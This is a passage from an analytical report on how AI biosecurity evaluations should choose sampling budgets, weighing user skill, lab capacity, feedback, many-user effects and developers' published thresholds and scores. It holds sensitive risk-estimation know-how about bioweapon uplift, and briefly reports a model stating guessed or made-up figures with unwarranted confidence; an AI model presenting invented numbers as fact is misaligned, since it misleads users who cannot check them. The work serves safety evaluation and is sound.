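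The number of attempts per success is the reciprocal of the precision ceiling. The skilled reader, with a ceiling of 49%, needs 2.1 attempts, and the weak checker, with a ceiling of 7.3%, needs about 14. These figures assume everyone carries out the protocols properly. An undiscriminating reader who does so only half the time needs 40 attempts per success, while a skilled reader who does so nine times in ten needs 2.3.

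Real experts may judge protocols less accurately than the skilled reader, whose rates are illustrative. The cancer researchers who forecast replications accepted most of the experiments that later failed. An expert who judged protocols only as well as BioPRM, the specialized AI reviewer, would need about five attempts per success, still far fewer than twenty. But a novice with access to BioPRM could do equally well.

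Some evidence suggests that expertise helps people catch a model's mistakes. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while other users tended to carry them forward. Some of the errors were figures that turned out to be guesses. In June, chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that the model stated numbers with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by working the numbers out independently, which a novice usually cannot do. These observations come from small groups of testers, so they do not give a value for t or f.

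### How laboratory capacity limits k

Sampling more draft protocols helps only if someone can try the good ones. The skilled reader keeps about 9% of the drafts they read, so they read about 11 to find one worth trying. If their laboratory has time for four attempts, they can use about 43 drafts, while someone who tries every draft can use only four.

The table shows how reading ability changes the number of drafts a person can use when they have four attempts. It assumes that p is 5% for every draft and that everyone carries out the protocols properly.

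| Reader | t | f | Drafts needed to fill four attempts | Attempts per success | Chance of success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every draft | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 19% |
| Weak checker | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 14 | 26% |
| Skilled reader | 0.9 | 0.05 | 43 | 2.1 | 93% |
| Skilled reader, stricter | 0.3 | 0.005 | 203 | 1.3 | 99.7% |

A skilled reader can still gain from drafts beyond the first 43, because having more to choose from lets them be stricter. But they would have to read almost five times as many to raise their chances from 93% to 99.7%.

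Large budgets matter most when the task is hard and the laboratory can test many drafts. Suppose the model is right only 0.5% of the time and the laboratory can make twenty attempts. The skilled reader could then use about 370 drafts and would have an 82% chance of success. With only 100 drafts, they would find about five worth trying, and their chance would be 36%, so even k = 100 is too small for this user. A person who tried twenty drafts without judging them would succeed less than 10% of the time.

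An evaluator could therefore choose the number of samples (k) by estimating how many physical attempts the imagined user can make (t) and dividing by the estimated share of drafts that the user would consider worth trying (f). Even a k based on rough estimates would be easier to defend than a round number such as 10 or 100.

### Results that are easier to trust

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Staff in a good laboratory can reduce these problems by running several attempts side by side, repeating doubtful ones, and including control samples with known results.

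Suppose a laboratory test passes 90% of working protocols but also 10% of faulty ones. Someone who tests all 100 drafts gets about 4.5 correct passes and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of the passes are correct. If a skilled reader uses the same test on only the nine drafts they kept, about 90% of the passes are correct. The table compares this with a clearer test that passes only 1% of faulty protocols.

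| Who chooses the protocols to try | A pass is right if the test passes 10% of faulty protocols | A pass is right if the test passes 1% of faulty protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who tries all 100 | 32% | 83% |
| Skilled reader who tries about nine | 90% | 99% |

A clear test can therefore make up for much of what a poor reader lacks, but it takes about a hundred attempts instead of nine.

Even professionals have to work to get clear results. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an automated laboratory where robots prepared four copies of each mixture. In early tests, results from supposedly identical copies could vary by more than 40%. The team changed some of the ingredients so that the machines could measure them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. A novice who made each mixture only once would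 not have known about this variation.

### Feeding results back into the next request

Pass@k assumes that a model's answers are independent, but they aren't when an expert tells the model the result of each attempt, because each new answer can build on the last.

Suppose a protocol depends on ten decisions and the model gets each one right 74% of the time, so all ten are right about 5% of the time. If a failed attempt shows only that something was wrong, the user has to ask for a new protocol each time and needs about 20 attempts on average. If each failure reveals one wrong decision, and the model reconsiders only that decision, the average falls to 4.5 attempts. If each failure reveals every wrong decision, it falls to 2.7. The chance of success within three attempts is then 84%, compared with 14% for three independent answers (pass@3).

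Pass@k therefore underestimates what this expert could achieve with a few answers. But the calculation assumes that the model again has a 74% chance of being right when it reconsiders a decision. If the model can't identify the right option, the expert who finds the fault can fix it only by supplying the answer.

A novice could ask the model to diagnose the failure, but models still seem to need help deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step without seeing what the laboratory had decided. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, and an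 expert may be better able than a novice to supply such a hint. However, each agent attempted each decision only once, so the test does not show whether several attempts would have included the right choice.

Anthropic tested directly whether models can learn from graded attempts. It showed several models eight earlier attempts at a task that involved predicting and designing biological sequences, along with the scores, and asked for better ones. Claude Mythos 5 did better on all but one of the measures. But the models also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the gain may not have come entirely from the feedback.

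Testers who examined Mythos 5 in June said it recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. Those who examined Mythos 5.1 in September found that it presented optimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged. A model that revises readily is more useful to someone whose challenges are correct, but it could also drop a good step because a novice wrongly objected to it.

### What happens when a laboratory does the checking

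Some published projects with harmless goals show how many candidates a laboratory may need to test. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to two steps of a routine method for copying DNA. Smith and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of making proteins outside living cells. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to particular proteins, an early step in developing some drugs.

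| Project | Candidates tested | Who or what checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio | 44 versions of one step over five rounds, and 13 of another in a single round | Scientists tried each version once and retested the best | The best version of each step, used together, made the method 79 times as efficient |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures over six rounds | An automated laboratory measured how much protein each mixture made | The best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record |
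| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | 1,320 protein designs | Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins | 354 designs attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets |

The first two projects used the same model, but Red Queen tested 57 candidates and Ginkgo tested tens of thousands, mainly because their laboratories differed. Red Queen's scientists ran eight to ten reactions per round by hand, while Ginkgo's robots could test 78 mixtures on a single plate. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the Ginkgo work, reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Red Queen's scientists would have had no use for 30,000 answers from the model unless they had a way to choose among them.

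The projects are weaker evidence about the value of feedback. In the Red Queen work, OpenAI reports that the step GPT-5 revised over five rounds became 2.6 times as efficient, while the step with only one round of suggestions became 36 times as efficient. That step may have had more room for improvement. In the Ginkgo work, the lowest cost fell with each round, but between rounds staff also improved the ingredients and the procedure, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Some of the improvement therefore came from experts who noticed what the system needed.

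Feedback can also mislead a model. When Red Queen's scientists retested the eight best reactions, many of the gains were smaller than they first appeared. OpenAI suggests that a single lucky result could have kept an unreliable group of reactions in later rounds. An expert can guard against this by retesting a surprising result before reporting it to the model, but each retest uses an attempt that could have gone to a new candidate.

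The protein designs required no laboratory feedback. Claude ran specialized design software, improved and screened its candidates by computer, and sent 30 designs per target for testing in each version of the experiment. About 27% worked, or one in every 3.7 tested. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical for the field, or one in every seven to ten. The computer screening thus did part of the filtering that a skilled reader does in the earlier calculation, and the user did not have to judge the designs.

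Success rates varied widely between targets. Up to 90% of the designs worked for some combinations of model and target, but for one target, none of 90 designs did. If every design had the average 27% chance of working, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible. A larger laboratory would probably have helped little with that target until someone found a better approach.

Before these results, in June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had produced strong drug-design candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. The announcement included no laboratory results for these candidates, which the company was still investigating, so nine in 14 is not yet a success rate in the sense used here.

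None of the projects had a comparison group of scientists working on the same problem without a model, so the projects do not measure uplift. They do show that models can propose experiments that succeed when a capable laboratory tests them.

### Trials of trained biologists

The most relevant controlled evidence comes from Anthropic's virology protocol trial with Claude Mythos Preview. The participants had PhDs in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence, and each had 16 hours. Graders counted the fatal mistakes, called critical failures, in each protocol. The table also includes the groups that used older models.

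| Group | Participants | Mean critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than a comparison group of six people with only the internet. The company had set a mean below 1.8 critical failures as its threshold for a notable result, and no group came close. The groups were small, and their conditions differed somewhat. People with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may help explain why they did better than those with the newer Opus 4.6.

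The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, and none of the five protocols that the model wrote alone did better. A perfect judge choosing among all 27 protocols would therefore still have picked one that would fail. On this task, a few dozen complete protocols would not have been enough, even for an expert. An expert might still do better by correcting one draft repeatedly or combining parts of several, which the trial did not test separately. Anthropic also cautions that there is a substantial gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

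In Anthropic's other Mythos Preview trial, all ten biologists' plans for a harmful scenario had critical shortcomings. Specialists in fields such as virology and biodefence used the same model and consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But the company accepts that specialists could find feasible approaches without the model, so it judges their results mainly by how much they said the model helped. The typical specialist rated that help two out of four, meaning that the model saved meaningful time, and no one rated it four.

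Anthropic's later assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do not list a repeat of the virology protocol trial. In June, five teams of three non-experts worked on another planning task with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most of the work, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. In September, specialists again gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of two out of four for biology. Both assessments rely heavily on ratings, and someone may rate a model as helpful without producing a better plan.

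No one seems to have published a controlled trial of experts using language models in a wet lab. Experts vary so much in experience that two small groups could differ a lot before the trial began. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert complete two similar, harmless tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. If they also recorded how many drafts each expert read, how many physical attempts they made and how many succeeded, they would learn how large a sampling budget experts use.

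### Why a larger budget may not mean more uplift

Someone who already knows how to do a task has little to gain from a model. An expert who would succeed 90% of the time with only the internet can gain at most ten percentage points, however many answers they draw. A novice who would succeed 5% of the time has much more room to improve, even if they can use only a few answers. Letting an expert draw many answers (a large k) is realistic, but the evaluator still has to subtract the expert's success rate without the model.

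AI may help experts mostly by saving them time. In the June assessment, pairs of people using Mythos 5 spent 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but no team did the work without AI for comparison, and no one tested the plans. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers were using AI a lot but getting less help from it in the laboratory. Faster planning is worth less if the experiments take as long as before.

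Extra answers may also be too similar to help. Experts and generalists who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. If all the drafts share a flaw, an expert who spots it still has no working protocol unless they can correct the design themselves.

The case for giving experts a larger budget is therefore strongest when a task is hard even for them and its results are quick to check, as long as the model's answers vary. For a routine procedure that most experts can already do, a high pass@100 is probably weak evidence of uplift.

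### Users who are neither novices nor experts

Many people have some of an expert's advantages. The crop-protection exercise compared plant-disease specialists with biologists from other fields (generalists). Each biologist worked with someone skilled in using language models. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. With Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart.

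These results suggest that good general training in biology, combined with a strong model, can make up for much of the specialist knowledge needed to write a plan. With so few teams, one talented person could have changed the ranking. The generalists had PhDs, so the results do not show that an untrained person could do the same. Specialists were also still modestly better at noticing small technical problems, including a conflict between parts of a plan that Mythos 5.1 did not flag. Such a problem could matter more in the laboratory than it did to the graders.

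An evaluator who divides everyone into novices and experts may give the wrong budget to someone in between. A biology graduate could be much better than a novice at rejecting bad protocols but no better at carrying out an unfamiliar technique. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as protection because they think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, fairly ordinary training could give a person some of the practical skill they lack. This would increase the number of useful attempts they could make, but might not make them much better at judging written protocols.

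Hired laboratories complicate the division further. In the protein-design project, outside companies made and tested the proteins, so the people who sent the designs did not need those skills. A customer with no laboratory experience could in principle buy the same kind of service for legitimate work. They would get more physical attempts and clearer results than a novice working alone, but hiring a laboratory would not by itself help them choose which designs to send. If they chose at random from the 5% model's designs, they would still need about twenty tests per success. Because they would pay for each test, their useful k would be close to the number they could afford. A company that screens its orders might also refuse a suspicious one.

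Automation could reduce the skill that customers need. For the Red Queen project, engineers built a robot to follow cloning protocols written in plain English. The robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as human scientists did, but one of GPT-5's suggestions led to a similar improvement for both, 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the scientists. A robot may therefore show which version of a method is better even if it performs the method less well than a person.

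Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments from ordinary written requests and coordinate the equipment that carries them out. The person making the request may not need much practical expertise, but the system still depends on people with that expertise, who built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the research does not show that novices could do dangerous work with such a system, or measure how much it would help them.

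When a user can hire a laboratory or use an automated one, the evaluator should count the attempts and expertise it provides, whatever the user's own training. A novice who hires scientists only to run tests still has to choose the protocols. If those scientists also review drafts and explain failures, the novice has all three of the expert's advantages, and a budget of one or two answers would be too small.

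## Do many novices together amount to a large budget?

A novice who cannot judge a model's answers gains almost nothing by drawing a hundred of them. A hundred novices who each act on a different answer are better placed as a group, because nobody has to recognize the correct answer in advance. Whoever happens to receive it can find out in the laboratory. If M people each act on one answer, and each answer is correct with probability p:

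chance that at least one person has a correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)^M

The pass@k formula also applies when the k samples go to different people. If a model is right 0.1% of the time and each person gets one answer, the chance that at least one person gets a correct answer is 63% among 1,000 people and over 99.9% among 10,000. A budget of one answer can therefore be enough for a claim about each novice but too small for a claim about everyone who uses the model.

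If each person has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1/p people succeeds is about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. There would be one harmful output a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none.

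### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Ordinary testing can hardly rule out successes this rare. To be 95% confident that 1,000 people together have less than a 5% chance of getting even one correct answer, an evaluator would have to draw about 58,000 answers to the same question and find every one wrong. Nobody is likely to pay experts to grade 58,000 protocols for each task, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests.

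In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat each request as having its own probability of producing a given output, because people phrase requests differently. The chance that n requests produce the output at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the population formula with unequal values of p. Much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may include none of them.

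The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated those high values from a trend. They measured the probability for each of 100 to 1,000 test requests, took the ten highest and fitted a line to them on a transformed scale. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by roughly the same factor, where p is the probability for the riskiest request. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has 1.7%.

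They tested this on computer-generated requests for harmful chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would do things like seek power. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off.

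One set of forecasts was for the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 requests would produce the output. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method. Even with the smaller error, a forecast of 1% could mean that the true chance is 0.05% or 20%.

Most of these misuse forecasts were about whether a model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is much easier to measure than whether a protocol works. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test, but someone who keeps failing may change what they ask.

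Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a newer approach using real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and compared the counts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with what happened after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, although the worst was 21 times too low. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, or 30 in a million, so the method could miss anything much rarer.

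Forecasts of this kind also depend on whose requests they are based on. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates of rare behaviour varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. A forecast based on ordinary users may therefore be inaccurate for the few who want to do harm.

### From users to completed experiments

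A person with a correct answer still has to carry it out. If a novice can do so 5% of the time, the chance of both getting a correct answer and completing the work is 0.1% × 5%, or 0.005%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 people succeeds then falls from 63% to 4.9%, and it takes 20,000 people to reach 63% again. An evaluator should not take the 5% from a trial like Hong's, where about 6% of novices completed the core sequence. That rate already includes the difficulty of finding a correct protocol, so multiplying it by p would count that difficulty twice.

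M is also much smaller than the number of users, because hardly any of them would attempt serious harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) studies one narrow scenario, in which a person acting alone deliberately causes an epidemic. Its estimates range from 0.01 to 0.3 serious attempts per million people a year, with the highest rate among trained laboratory biologists. At a rate of 0.03, 100 million people would make three attempts a year. If each person making an attempt acted on one answer from the 0.1% model, the chance that any of them had a correct answer would be 0.3% a year, and the chance that any of them also carried it out would be about 0.015%.

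Plausible values for these rates span several orders of magnitude, because Righetti had to infer them from other kinds of violence, a handful of past cases and a survey. But an evaluator who puts the total number of users into the formula makes a far larger error.

The few people who do try may ask for more than one answer. Righetti estimates that about 16% of those willing to spend a month on such a project would spend six months. Forecasts from the survey imply that people who spend at least six months would account for 85% of the successes among science graduates. If so, more of the danger comes from a few people who try many times than from many people who each try once, and the budget allowed to each person matters again.

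Whether many weak attempts produce more successes than a few strong ones depends on how many steps the project has. Suppose 1,000 novices each get each step right half the time and one expert gets each step right 95% of the time. In a 20-step project, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for all the novices combined and 0.36 for the expert. In a five-step project, it is 31 for the novices and 0.77 for the expert. *Who Should We Fear More* uses a more general model and similarly finds that a highly capable actor is more likely to be the source of a biological event, even though less capable people are far more numerous. It also finds that this can quickly reverse as the number of necessary steps falls. An AI model that removes steps could therefore raise the risk from novices as a group more than one that makes each step slightly easier.

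Multiplying average success rates can also make the risk look too low. Suppose 5% of people succeed at each of two stages. If success at one stage is independent of success at the other, 0.25% succeed at both. But if one person in ten succeeds at each stage half the time and everyone else always fails, the average at each stage is still 5%, yet 2.5% succeed at both. Righetti makes this point about people who manage the laboratory work, since they are probably better than average at the rest of the project too.

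### When everyone fails at the same task

The population formula assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently. But if a model cannot solve a task, it cannot solve it for anyone. The table shows the chance that at least one person gets a correct answer to a randomly chosen task, for three sets of tasks with the same average p of 0.1%.

| Tasks | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
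|---|---|---|---|
| All have a p of 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half have a p of 0.2%, the rest zero | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in twenty has a p of 2%, the rest zero | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

When half of the tasks have a p of zero, the group's average chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many people try. The 43% for 1,000 people is the average of an 86% chance on tasks the model can sometimes solve and a zero chance on the rest.

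Real models fail in this way. Brown and colleagues gave competitive programming problems to Gemma-2B, a small open model, which solved them on 0.02% of tries on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 tries per problem would have solved about 86% of them, but the model solved only 7.1%. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems with 10,000 tries per problem.

However, even 10,000 failures are compatible with a p of up to 0.03%. At that rate, 10,000 people would have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer between them.

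People who use different models only partly avoid the problem, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar considered dividing attempts at mathematics problems between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. This would have raised coverage by about five percentage points if the models' failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. In a public test of 175 software agents on 500 real programming problems, 26 problems went unsolved. This test is perhaps the closest published parallel to a population of users, because different teams built the agents and each agent made one attempt per problem.

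Differences between tasks can undermine the population argument, but differences between users have a much smaller effect, and in the opposite direction. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude, so p may vary a lot from person to person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people phrase a question in a way that gives each of them a 10% chance of a correct answer, and the other 990 have no chance. The average p is still 0.1%, and the chance that at least one person gets a correct answer is 65%, slightly more than the 63% if all 1,000 people had the same p.

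### When one person checks an answer and shares it

The estimates so far assume that everyone works alone. If one person with expertise and a laboratory draws many answers, finds a protocol that works and shares it, the others no longer need to sample, and their chance of success is their chance of carrying out the protocol. Suppose 20 novices can each carry out a correct protocol 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 0.1% if each draws one answer from the 0.1% model, and 64% if they all use the shared protocol.

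This depends on how well the first person checked the protocol. The skilled reader from the earlier examples, who draws a hundred answers from the 5% model and chooses by reading alone, picks a correct one 49% of the time. If that reader shares their choice untested, the group's chance of success is 31%, because everyone fails together when the protocol is wrong. Novices also have to know whom to trust, because if many people circulate untested protocols, a novice again has many documents that they cannot judge.

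A shared protocol may also leave out tacit knowledge, as the laser papers in Collins's study did. The recipients no longer have to choose an answer, but they may lack the technique to make the protocol work, even though it worked for the sender.

If a checked protocol becomes widely available, later novices can find it without the model. A trial comparing novices who use the model with people who use only the internet might then show no uplift, even though the model had helped the person who produced the protocol. Testing novices with a small budget is therefore reassuring only if evaluators have also tested what a capable user can obtain with a large one.

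### One novice or any novice?

Inability claims often merge two statements: that a typical novice could not achieve a certain result with the model, and that no novice is likely to achieve it. An evaluator can support the first with a realistic k and a measured success rate. To support the second, the evaluator also needs to specify how many people would try and the period the claim covers, and to make some allowance for failures they share.

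The same evidence can be reassuring about one novice and worrying about many. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, times the harm if it does. It notes that even a large improvement in the stages that depend on information may barely raise the overall chance of success if the physical stages remain very hard. This is right for one person, who will still almost certainly fail if a model raises their chance from 0.01% to 0.09%. But if 1,000 people try, the same improvement raises the chance of at least one success from 9.5% to 59%.

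A model could also affect how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. Tests of novices measure only efficacy uplift, so they would not show whether a model attracted more people to a difficult project by making it look manageable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise keeps attempts per actor separate from the chance of success. Biology evaluators could do the same, instead of raising k for one novice to represent many novices.

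Righetti shows how to get from an individual result to an aggregate one. Suppose a trial found that an AI model enabled another 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and the model could also help with the rest of the plan. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven outside reviewers gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In Righetti's calculation, the number of people capable of such an attack grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that are less likely to try. The 90% interval for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. One of the least certain inputs is how many people would try, which no test of a model's answers can measure.

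## Which budgets do AI developers report, and do they fit the users described?

A developer's safety framework usually describes the kind of person or team that a model must not help too much, and that description should determine the sampling budget (k) in its tests. But developers often publish scores without making clear which budget they used.

### The users in the thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, uses two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model is at the High level if it can meaningfully assist "novice" actors in creating known severe threats. It is at the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

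Anthropic's levels are similar. In assessing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described a CB-1 model as one that could help "someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. A CB-2 model is capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to low- to medium-resourced actors, describing users by their resources instead of their training. Resources largely determine how many physical attempts a person can make, but have little effect on whether the person can recognize a good protocol.

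The other descriptions do not settle that question either. OpenAI's 2024 definition of High referred to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Such a person might reject some bad protocols that a philosophy graduate would accept. Someone with a "basic technical background" could also be an engineer, whose training would help more with equipment than with biology. None of the three companies' descriptions specifies the user's acceptance rates, t and f, or whether the user can get a protocol tested.

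The second half of OpenAI's Critical level covers systems that work without a human user. If a system designs, tests and corrects its own work, it relies on its own judgement instead of a user's, so the relevant budget is the number of designs it can make and test.

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their strongest models cannot help novices. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) judged its o3 and o4-mini models to be below High. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the main GPT-5 reasoning model as High, although OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice". OpenAI has since treated GPT-6 Astra as High too, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same biological rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. The remaining claims about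 what these models cannot do therefore concern the upper levels, where the user is an expert or a well-resourced team and could realistically draw many samples. Claims about novices still matter for less capable models.

### What the published scores count

In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting and reported a consensus@10 score, which is based on the most common of ten answers to each question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' methods in July 2025. It found that OpenAI used consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions and Anthropic used pass@5 for long-form virology tasks, while Google DeepMind did not mention repeated sampling. Of the seven companies it covered, three (DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI) had reported no tests.

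The table adds two more recent sets of results. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI before release.

| Model | Test | Budget (k) | Scoring rule | User the score would describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 10 | Most common answer | Someone who asks ten times and counts |
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Multiple-choice biology | 32 | Most common answer | Someone who asks 32 times and counts |
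| Anthropic's models, 2025 | Long-form virology | 5 | Success if any answer is correct | Someone who always recognizes the best of five |
| Google DeepMind's models, 2025 | Biology | None mentioned | – | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four troubleshooting tests for High | Not stated in the text | Share correct, with and without credit for refusals | Unclear, though the threshold names a novice |
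| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four prediction tests for Critical | Not stated in the text | Accuracy across many predictions | Unclear, though the threshold names an expert |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 (SecureBio) | Virology troubleshooting | 1 | Accuracy over at least ten runs, leaving out refusals | Someone who asks once |

Consensus scores suit a novice only on questions with a short list of options, and pass@5 fits an expert better than a novice. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, pass@5 is 23%, but the skilled reader from the earlier examples would end up with a correct answer 19% of the time, and the weak checker 7%.

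SecureBio repeats runs for a different purpose, which is to estimate more precisely how often a single answer is correct. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) both give accuracy calculated over at least ten runs of a test. The repeated runs increase the test size, n, but k is still one.

A reader could easily mistake such a score for pass@10. Suppose an evaluator asks three questions ten times each. The model answers the first correctly nine times, the second three times and the third never. It also gives the same wrong answer to the second question five times. These thirty answers produce an average of 40%, a pass@10 of 67% and a consensus@10 of 33%.

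For GPT-6 Astra's High tests, OpenAI compared the model with thresholds based on experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, with short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

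The result on tacit knowledge depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The two scores imply that the model declined to answer fully on about 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI counts these as successes to get a cautious upper limit, which puts the model above the threshold. Dropping refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%. If refusals counted as failures, the model would be well below the threshold.

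The choice of k could have decided the result on ProtocolQA. If the model had a 41% chance of answering each question correctly, its pass@2 would be 66%, above the 54% threshold, though it would be lower if the model could not answer some questions. A fair comparison would also give the experts the same number of tries. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80% threshold comes from taking the most common answer among several experts, so scoring the model on a single answer would compare one attempt with a group vote.

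The Critical tests raise a different problem. In one, the model predicts how small changes affect the function of a human protein. The better of two versions of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, against a provisional threshold of 0.60. This score measures accuracy across all the predictions, but an expert with a laboratory would test only the most promising ones. A more informative measure for this user would be how often at least one of the model's top twenty suggestions works.

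OpenAI also uses a majority rule to combine the results of its Critical tests. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it skipped one of the three tests because the results of the other two were below their thresholds. This is reasonable if the tests measure roughly the same ability, but harder to defend if they measure different ones, because an expert may need help with only the one step holding them back.

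### Clearer budgets in cybersecurity

OpenAI is more explicit about k when it tests hacking. On SRE-Bench, in which models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at pass@4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes two other rules. On a test of flaws in web applications, OpenAI averages the results of three attempts, because an attacker who has to try many times spends more and is easier to detect. On simulated networks, the model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

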